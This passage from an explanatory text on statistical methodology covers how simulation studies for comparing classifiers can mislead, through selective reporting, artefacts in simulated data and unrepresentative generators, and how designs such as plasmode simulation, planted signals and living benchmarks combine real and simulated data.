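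The researchers could also have made AINET look better by switching measures. In scenarios with very small samples, a rare class and few class 1 cases per feature, logistic regression and random forests did better than AINET on the planned Brier score, but AINET did better on a rescaled version of it. The rescaling depends on how common class 1 is in the test data, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting the rescaled scores.

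A researcher could also exploit chance differences. The protocol limited the risk of any false difference to 5% within each scenario, so about 6 of the 128 scenarios would have shown a significant difference even if AINET had been exactly as good as all its competitors everywhere. The researcher could then publish only the scenarios in AINET's favour.

Readers who see only the final paper have few signs that a simulated comparison is misleading. The paper may leave out a competing method, especially the one that the new method modifies, or it may use a narrow or odd set of scenarios without explaining the choice. Running the published code on similar scenarios is a stronger check, because it shows whether the new method's advantage holds beyond the scenarios in the paper.

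### Clues that only simulated data contain

Simulated data can also contain unintended clues to the correct answer. The best-known example comes from causal discovery. Unlike classification, which assigns a label to each case, causal discovery produces a diagram of which variables influence which others. Researchers often test causal-discovery methods on simulated data because the true diagram is rarely known for real data.

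In 2021, Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that in many of these simulations, variance tends to increase from causes to effects. Suppose the first variable is pure noise with variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus new noise with variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance puts causes before their effects. They built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables this way and then uses regression to decide which earlier variables influence each later one. On common simulated benchmarks, it did about as well as leading methods. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, several leading methods did much worse, so those methods had also benefited from the differences in variance.

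On real data, the variance of a variable depends on its units. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the variance by a million without changing what causes what. A method that relies on variances can therefore do very well in the simulation and fail on real measurements.

Rescaling does not remove every clue. In 2023, a team that included the same three researchers found that the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict also tends to rise from causes to effects. Rescaling does not change these shares, which are 50%, 75%, 83%, 88% and 80% in a chain of five variables like the one above.

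Simulations of classification can contain similar clues. For example, a generator might produce many features, where the relevant ones have a mean of −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the irrelevant ones have a mean of 0 in both. If all features have variance 1 within each class and the classes are equally common, a relevant feature has a total variance of 2 and an irrelevant one has a variance of 1. With 100 training cases, the estimated variance would typically be within about 0.25 of the true value for a relevant feature and 0.14 for an irrelevant one. A method could therefore find most of the relevant features by choosing those with the largest variances, without using the labels. The most variable features may also be the most informative in some real data, but the researcher would need evidence of that from the field in question.

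Generators built from real patients can have artefacts too. The code that Austin and colleagues published for their 2021 study applies the random forest to the same patients it was trained on. About 63% of the trees were trained on any given one of these patients, so the forest's prediction for that patient is biased towards the patient's actual outcome. As a result, a training patient who died gets a higher "true" probability of death than a similar new patient would. Training and test patients in the simulation therefore differ in a way that real earlier and later patients do not. The published results don't show whether this affected the ranking. For each training patient, the generator could instead have used only the trees that were not trained on that patient.

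Researchers can look for clues by including a crude method that uses only a possible clue, such as sorting by variance. If it performs about as well as serious methods, something is wrong with the simulation. Researchers can also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as rescaling features or shuffling their order, and see whether the ranking changes. These checks only find clues that somebody has thought of.

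### Preregistration, blinding and neutral teams

A public, dated protocol would have exposed all three changes to the AINET study. Researchers can still change their plans if they publish dated amendments that explain what they changed and why. Pawel and colleagues recommend protocols but admit that nobody knows how well they work for simulations. Unlike a medical trial on thousands of patients, a simulation may take one afternoon and leave no trace, so a researcher can secretly try generators until one gives the desired result and only then write the protocol.

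In a blinded analysis, someone replaces the names of the methods with random labels, and the researchers decide how to handle failed runs and which summaries to report before they learn which method is which. Alternatively, one group can generate the data and another can analyse them. Random labels protect the analysis but not the choice of generator, which comes earlier. Researchers can also sometimes easily identify a method despite its label, for example if it is the only one that ever fails to produce a result.

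Researchers with no stake in any of the methods have less reason to make biased choices. Austin and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 71 medical studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, mostly on real data. The review found no difference on average in comparisons with a low risk of bias, but in those with a high risk, machine learning had an advantage equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

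Even neutral researchers can know some methods better than others. The blood-pressure study was meant to be neutral, but its neural networks may have needed more expert attention. Smith and colleagues point out that a statistician may be good at adding complex effects to a Cox model but unsure how to tune a neural network. They recommend working with people who know the competing methods. Neutral researchers also have to choose a generator, which can unintentionally suit one method.

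### Separating methods from generators

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025, revised October 2026) proposes a way to stop people from testing new methods mainly on their own generators. A field would first collect its existing methods, generators and performance measures in one public benchmark. Anyone with a new method would then run it on the stored datasets and upload the results, and anyone with a new generator would run the existing methods on it. Designing a good generator would count as a contribution in its own right.

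Their prototype covers methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more often than non-significant ones, rather than classifiers. It combines four sets of generators from earlier simulation studies. One method, p-uniform*, did consistently well on two of the sets but behaved erratically on the other two, where some simulated collections contained few or no non-significant results. Testing on only the first two sets could have hidden this problem. Bartoš helped develop one of the other methods in the benchmark, but other people had developed all the generators.

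The overall ranking in such a benchmark depends on how its organisers average the results. Suppose method A leads by 3 points on a set with 10 scenarios and trails by 1 point on a set with 90. A is 1 point ahead overall if each set counts equally, but 0.6 points behind if each scenario does. Someone could therefore help a method by contributing many similar scenarios that suit it. Bartoš and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to rule out poor methods and to learn how performance depends on the data.

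They also acknowledge that developers could tune their methods to the public scenarios. This would be especially easy with pretrained classifiers, because a developer could include data from the benchmark's generators in pretraining. The benchmark's organizers could keep some generators secret until the test, but each would lose much of its value once published.

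## Combining real and simulated data

Several designs combine real data with a known truth, and what a result is worth depends on which parts are real.

| Design | What is real | What is known | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasmode simulation | The feature values of each case | Each case's class probability | The model that supplies those probabilities |
| Generator fitted to real data | Numbers estimated from real data, such as averages | The whole data-generating process | The shape of the distributions and their link to the class |
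| Planted signal | The background data, or the model behind them | The pattern that separates the classes | That real classes differ by patterns of this kind |
| Generative model with a computable density | The examples used to train the model | Each generated case's class probability | That generated cases resemble real ones in the ways that matter |

### Plasmode simulation

Plasmode simulation keeps the real feature values and replaces the labels. With the hospital's 5,000 records, it would go like this:

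1. Fit a model to the real records that gives every patient a probability p of returning within a month.
2. Draw some patients as a training set, for example 1,000, and keep the others as test cases.
3. Give each patient a new label, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
4. Train both methods on the new labels and test them on the other patients.
5. Repeat from step 2 with fresh draws.

From step 3 on, p is the true class probability because the researcher has set it. The Bayes error is the average over patients of the smaller of p and 1 − p, as in the four-kind example. Suppose the model gives 70% of patients a p of 0.05, 20% a p of 0.2 and 10% a p of 0.75. Then 15% of patients return, as in the real records, and the Bayes error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.10. A classifier that gets 13% of the new labels wrong has an excess error of 3 percentage points.

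The 10% is the Bayes error of the simulated data, not the hospital's own, even though the features are real. It depends on the model that assigns each patient's p. With the same 5,000 records, a crude model that gives every patient a p of 0.15 would put the Bayes error at 15%, while a model flexible enough to memorise the real labels would give every patient a p of 0 or 1 and put it at zero.

The researcher can also make the problem easier or harder without touching the features, by multiplying every patient's log-odds by a constant c:

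new p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^c)

In the four-kind population, c = 2 lowers the Bayes error from 25% to 13%, and c = 0.5 raises it to 36%. On the hospital's patients, c = 2 would also reduce the share who return from 15% to about 10%, so the researcher would have to shift all the log-odds back up to change only the strength of the signal.

The weak point is step 1. The Ontario heart studies showed that the method used to model the labels often does well in the later comparison, and using real features does not prevent this.

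### A test of plasmode against fully simulated data

Researchers often claim that plasmode simulation gives more realistic results than parametric simulation, in which they also specify the features' distribution. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, tested this claim for five classification methods: ridge and lasso logistic regression, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and random forests. They needed to know the right answer, so they simulated the "real" dataset too. It had 100 cases and 2, 10, 50 or 150 features, some skewed, some with two peaks and some with outliers. A logistic model determined the labels.

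They first ran the methods 500 times on data from this true process. With 2 features, the lasso was the most accurate (95.1%) and random forests the least (92.3%). With 150 features, support vector machines were the most accurate (71.0%) and the lasso the least (63.2%). They then simulated data as researchers would if they had to guess the process. The parametric simulations used either the true feature distribution or a wrong one, while the plasmode simulations drew rows from one dataset of 100 cases. Both kinds used either the true label model or one with effects half as strong, twice as strong or absent.

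When all its assumptions were correct, parametric simulation estimated the methods' performance better than plasmode simulation did. When the assumed feature distribution was wrong, its errors soon exceeded those of plasmode simulation, which doesn't assume one. A wrong label model worsened both about equally. More features made the estimates worse, especially for plasmode simulation. Stolte and colleagues doubt that plasmode simulation scales well, although they point out that a parametric simulation with 150 features also requires many more assumptions.

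A careful researcher would notice some of the wrong distributions. With 50 features, shifting them all by half their range while keeping the label model the same put nearly every case in one class, and three of the methods could not train. Anyone who looked at such data would adjust the label model. Using wrong correlations did little harm, but the true correlations were mostly close to zero, so the wrong ones were never far off.

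The results for rankings are harder to interpret, because the simulated order of the five methods varied a lot and a wrong generator sometimes came closer to the true order than the right one. Noise is a likely reason, since each ranking came from a single dataset of 100 cases. At an accuracy of about 94%, the standard error with 100 cases is 2.4 points, while the lasso's true lead over support vector machines was only 0.8 points. An actual simulation study would average its repetitions before ranking the methods. Averaging would help plasmode simulation less, since all its repetitions reuse the same 100 rows and share whatever is odd about them. Each way of resampling also had its own set of 100 rows, which may be part of why none was consistently best.

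The study varied the strength of the label model but not its form. If the real risk depends on a combination of features and the fitted model has no term for it, plasmode simulation will leave that combination out. The study doesn't show how much this would distort a ranking.

### A current design from transplant medicine

*Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction* (Hoessly, Frossard and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a plasmode study, published before the study was run. The study will use the records of 3,395 adults who received a kidney transplant in Switzerland between 2008 and 2021. Six models will be fitted to the real outcomes: logistic regression with curved effects, the lasso, ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees and a method that joins straight-line pieces. Each fitted model will generate labels in turn, and all six methods will be compared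 as learning methods, as in the Ontario design.

The main question is which strategy for choosing features before training gives the best predictions. The protocol leaves four of the recorded features out of all six label models, so the researchers can count how often each strategy selects features known to be irrelevant. Combining the six models with training sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients gives 18 scenarios, each repeated 1,500 times.

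The test patients are those left over after drawing the training set. No patient is in both sets, so a method can't benefit from memorising patients' records. Every patient can end up in either set, which avoids the mismatch between training and test patients that the random-forest generator caused in the Ontario study. The forest's probabilities may still be too extreme, which would make the Bayes error too low, but this would affect training and test patients alike.

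### Generators fitted to real data

A researcher can estimate averages, spreads and effects from a real dataset and put them into a parametric generator. Sauer and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this to plasmode simulation, which reuses real rows. First, a hospital that can't publish its records may be able to publish the estimates. Second, people can inspect a formula, whereas a chance correlation in a real dataset passes into a plasmode simulation unnoticed.

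A generator fitted to one hospital's data may be realistic and still not represent the hospitals the conclusions are meant for. Two reviews of published simulations found that studies that based their generators on real data almost always used one or two datasets, and usually seemed to choose them for convenience. Sauer and colleagues want researchers to choose the datasets from a stated source by written rules, as in a good study on real data.

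When estimates come from several datasets, each dataset's values can be kept together, which gives one scenario per dataset, or crossed with values from the others. Crossing makes it easier to separate the effects of individual properties, but three properties estimated from 15 datasets give 3,375 combinations. Some of these may be unrealistic, such as the 500 features of one dataset with the 60 cases of another.

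Their first example concerns medical trials in which the outcome is one of seven ordered grades. They compared four significance tests on simulated trials with 60 to 600 patients. They used four pairs of grade probabilities that they invented and 15 pairs estimated from trials in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which they found by screening 270 articles from 2017 to 2022. The invented pairs mostly had larger differences between the treatments, so all four tests looked more powerful on them. In small trials, the two tests that ignore the order of the grades fell further behind on the invented probabilities than on the real ones, while in large trials the two that use the order fell further behind on the real ones. Some of the real treatments may have had no effect, which would explain part of the contrast.

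The second example starts from an earlier study of methods for finding genes that are more or less active in tumours than in healthy tissue. That study took its gene-activity values from one kidney cancer dataset. Sauer and colleagues kept its design and added 13 datasets from other cancers, which raised the number of scenarios from 8 to 112 for the 11 methods they could run. They conclude from the two examples that using invented values or a single dataset can give an incomplete picture of a method, with results that don't generalise well. Neither example compares classifiers, but simulating classification data also requires feature distributions and effect sizes, so the same problem could easily arise.

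### Planted signals

Another approach starts with realistic data in which the classes don't differ, then adds a difference. Immunologists do this with immune receptors, the proteins that white blood cells use to recognise germs. A blood sample can contain hundreds of thousands of different receptors, of which perhaps only a handful respond to a given disease. Researchers want to use all of a person's sampled receptors to classify them as sick or healthy, but for real patients they rarely know which receptors matter.

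In a 2022 study, Chakravarthi Kanduri and colleagues generated realistic collections of receptors and planted short patterns in the collections of "sick" people, varying how common and how complicated the patterns were. Logistic regression with a penalty that removes most features was still accurate when only one receptor in 50,000 carried the signal. Anyone planning a more elaborate method can use this result to see where a simple one is already good enough.

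The researcher knows the planted pattern exactly, but the difficulty of the problem also depends on how often the pattern occurs naturally. If each person has 100,000 receptors and the pattern is planted at random in one in 50,000 of a sick person's receptors, sick people will have two planted receptors on average, and about 14% of them will have none. If the pattern never occurs naturally and half of the people are sick, the Bayes error is about 7%. But if the pattern is a run of four amino acids, it would occur by chance in about one receptor in 13,000, assuming that all 20 amino acids are equally common and each receptor is 15 amino acids long. Healthy people would then have 7.5 receptors with the pattern on average, and sick people 9.5. Even a classifier given the exact pattern would be wrong about 36% of the time.

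Success on simulated data shows that a method can find the kind of pattern that was planted. Only biological evidence can show whether a real disease leaves that kind of pattern or instead slightly changes thousands of receptors.

### Generated images with a known Bayes error

Nobody can write down a formula for photographs of cats, but some neural networks that generate images come with a density, a number for how likely the network is to produce any given image. If p_k(x) is the density of image x in class k, and π_k is the share of that class, the true class probability is

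π_k p_k(x) / Σ_j π_j p_j(x)

where the sum runs over all classes. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021), Ryan Theisen and colleagues used normalizing flows, which turn random noise into an image by steps that can also run backwards. They gave each class its own normal distribution of noise and passed all classes through the same network. Because the steps are reversible, the image contains exactly the same information about the class as the noise did. The Bayes error for the images therefore equals the Bayes error for the noise, which is much easier to calculate.

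For two equally common classes with normal noise of standard deviation τ and means a distance d apart, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is Φ(−d/(2τ)). With d = 2 and τ = 1, this is 15.9%, the same as for Generator 1 in the section on building simulations, although the cases here are images. Reducing τ to 0.5 lowers it to 2.3%, so a researcher can set the difficulty by changing τ.

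Theisen and colleagues trained flows on standard image collections and tested leading classifiers on the generated images. Some classifiers came very close to the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate, on some collections but not all. This Bayes error is exact only for the generated images. If the flow blurs a detail that distinguishes two kinds of shirt, the generated shirts are harder to tell apart than real ones, and if it leaves out unusual shirts, they are easier to tell apart. Ushio and colleagues later estimated the Bayes error from human disagreement about real photographs, which avoids any errors a generator might introduce but requires many judgments of each image.

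### Whether simulated rankings match real ones

All these designs borrow from real data in the hope that methods will rank as they would on real data, but researchers more often test whether artificial data are useful for training. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), the most common way to judge artificial tables is to train methods on them and test the resulting classifiers on real data. Good scores on this test don't show that the tables rank methods correctly. Suppose A and B reach 88% and 86% when trained on real data, and 85% and 86% when trained on artificial data. Training on the artificial tables lowers the average score by only 1.5 points, but it makes B look better than A. The survey also describes a stricter test, which checks whether the conclusions of published papers still hold when someone repeats the analysis on an artificial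 version of the data.

Direct comparisons of rankings exist mainly in specialised fields, and the results are mixed. In *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023), Helena Crowell and colleagues examined simulators of single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Most simulators could not reproduce complicated experiments without adding artificial effects. Methods for merging data from several experiments looked better on the simulated data than they should have, and the rankings of methods for grouping cells were potentially unreliable. It was also unclear which properties a simulation has to match for its rankings to be right, so a simulator can pass many checks of realism and still give little reason to trust its ranking.

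*GraphUniverse* (2025) compares two generators of artificial graphs, which are networks that might represent people and their friendships, for example. For each of six real datasets, it checks whether neural networks designed for graphs rank in the same order on artificial graphs as on the real data. Rankings from the GraphUniverse generator had strong positive correlations with the real ones. Those from an older generator, GraphWorld, agreed poorly, and several of the correlations were negative. The people who ran this test also built the GraphUniverse generator, so an independent repeat would be welcome. The contrast does show how much can depend on the generator, since users relying on GraphWorld would sometimes have chosen worse models.

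*Synthics* (2026) compares different settings of learning methods on simulated data that imitate measurements from physics. The average ranking of the settings on these data was close to their ranking on real data. Pure noise gave a ranking unrelated to the real one, so not just any dataset would have produced the right order. Many of the best settings performed almost equally well, so a user who chose even the tenth best on average would have lost little performance. When the top settings are this close, a simulation can get their order wrong and still lead to a good choice. The score measured how well the settings predicted numbers, so this is evidence about regression, not classification.

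*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four AI models on finding road debris in drone photographs, using 76 real images and 200 artificial ones. All four scored lower and raised more false alarms on the artificial images, but they ranked the same on both sets. In 10,000 repeated draws of 76 artificial images, chosen to match the number of real ones, Gemini always came first, and the full order matched in 71% of draws. Two unrelated rankings of four models would have a one in four chance of agreeing on the winner. The repeated draws show that the result doesn't depend on a few images, but it is still only one case of agreement, on one task.

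There is little evidence on whether simulations built on real data correctly rank the methods most people use on tabular data, such as patient or customer records. Stolte and colleagues studied rankings of such methods directly, but they used an invented data-generating process in place of real data. A convincing test would take many real datasets, simulate a copy of each, run the same ten or so methods on both, and report how often the method that ranks first on the copy does badly on the original. Until someone does this on a large scale, a ranking from such a simulation is a reasonable prediction of the real ranking, but users still have to check it.

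### Merging, connecting and embedding

Researchers can run separate studies on real and simulated data instead of mixing the two in one dataset. Friedrich and Friede distinguish three ways of combining such studies, borrowed from social research that uses both interviews and statistics. They illustrate each way with a study that one of them worked on, but none of these studies compares classifiers.

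- **Merging** means carrying out both studies and discussing the results together. One team compared methods for pooling medical studies on 40 published collections and then in a simulation. Only the simulation could show how often the methods' intervals contained the true value.
- **Connecting** means using real data to design the simulation. Friedrich and Friede based part of a simulation on an early trial of a Covid-19 treatment.
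- **Embedding** means adding a small study of one kind to a large one of the other, typically a single real example at the end of a long simulation paper.

Embedding is the usual practice in statistics, but it adds the least evidence, because one real dataset can't show whether a result comes from the method or from the data. It can even mislead readers. Friedrich and Friede left the Covid-19 trial itself out of their final paper because some of the methods would not run on it and the rest all gave nearly the same answer. A reader who saw only that example might have concluded that the choice of method doesn't matter.

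They also write that real data can inform a simulation but not the reverse. A simulation can't produce real data, but it can produce a prediction that can determine which real datasets to examine next.

### A working sequence

This suggests an order of work in which each kind of data does what the other can't:

1. Find a difference between two methods on real data.
2. Form a hypothesis about its cause.
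3. Vary that cause in a simulation, hold the rest fixed, and write down what the result predicts.
4. Test the prediction on real datasets that played no part in the first two steps.

Suppose random forests beat logistic regression by 2 points on the hospital's data. A doctor suggests that both very young and very old patients are likely to return, and that logistic regression can't represent this because it treats the effect of age as a straight line.

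In a simple simulation with age as the only feature, 10% of patients are at high risk, with a 0.8 probability of returning, and the rest are at low risk, with a probability of about 0.08. Again 15% return overall, and the Bayes error is 9%. The researcher varies s, the share of all patients who are both very young and at high risk, from zero to 5%, and makes the other high-risk patients very old. The Bayes error stays at 9% throughout. A rule with a single age cut-off can catch only one of the two high-risk groups. If it misses the young one, its excess error is 0.6 × s, which is 2 points when s is 3.3% and 3 points when s is 5%. Logistic regression may do worse if it puts the cut-off in a bad place, and a random forest needs enough patients to find both groups, so the researcher still has to run both methods. A plasmode version with the hospital's own records would show whether the effect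 remains when the methods can also use the other features.

The simulation can show that the proposed cause is enough to produce a lead of this size, but not that it produced the lead in the real data. A missing combination of features could also give random forests a 2-point lead, so the researcher needs a prediction that differs between the two explanations. One such prediction is that the lead should be larger at hospitals with many high-risk young patients. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3 points across hospitals, detecting a 3-point difference between hospitals with and without such patients takes about 16 hospitals in each group. The groups may also differ in other ways, as in any comparison of dataset characteristics.

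Changing the method usually takes less work than changing the data. Giving logistic regression a curved age effect should remove most of the lead if age is the cause, but very little if the cause is a combination of other features. The researcher can try this at every new hospital and compare the two versions of logistic regression on the same patients. If the improvement averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 2 points, about eight hospitals are enough. Hooker's experiments on search programs followed the same logic.

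The prediction may well fail. If the curved effect closes the gap in the simulation but not at the new hospitals, logistic regression has the suspected weakness, but that weakness doesn't explain its lower accuracy on these patients. The search for a cause then starts again from step 2.

### BRIDGE

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, October 2026) uses both kinds of data on a larger scale, though not in this order. It compares rules for deciding whether to replace a classifier already in use with an updated version. The naive rule accepts any update that scores better on the validation data, even when the same data was used to pick that update from 173 candidates. Sunaryono's own rule, also called BRIDGE, divides the data into three parts and tests each choice on the part not used to make it. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. An accepted update counts as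 a false improvement if it brings no gain on a separate set of cases held in reserve.

| Rule | False improvements, 11 new real datasets | False improvements, 1,400 simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| McNemar's test | 12.0% | 34.8% |
| Corrected resampled t-test | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Separate test set (one third of the data) | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Sunaryono proves an upper limit on the rate of false improvements. The proof requires tasks drawn independently from one population, so it applies to the simulated tasks but not to any collection of real datasets. On the simulated tasks, BRIDGE accepted 475 updates, of which 8 were false improvements, and the limit was 3.56%. Each task also had 100,000 reserve cases, so there was little doubt about which updates were real improvements. The results on the real datasets, 76 in all including further collections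 and clinical tasks, show that the rule also works on data nobody designed.

In Friedrich and Friede's terms, this is mostly merging, with some connecting, because Sunaryono designed the simulated tasks so that the naive rule would fail about as often as on real data. That match didn't extend to the other rules. McNemar's test was clearly better than the naive rule on the new real datasets but much worse on the simulated tasks. One possible reason is that the test is based on accuracy, while the study measured improvement by a version of the F1 score, and the two measures may conflict more often in the simulated tasks.

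The parts of BRIDGE also differed in how much they helped. Adding only the half-point threshold to the naive rule reduced false improvements from 19.1% to 10.2% on the real datasets, but only from 20.7% to 16.4% on the simulated ones. The study doesn't explain this difference. Researchers could start the working sequence from it by guessing which property of the tasks makes the threshold effective, varying that property in the generator, and checking the prediction on datasets outside the 76.
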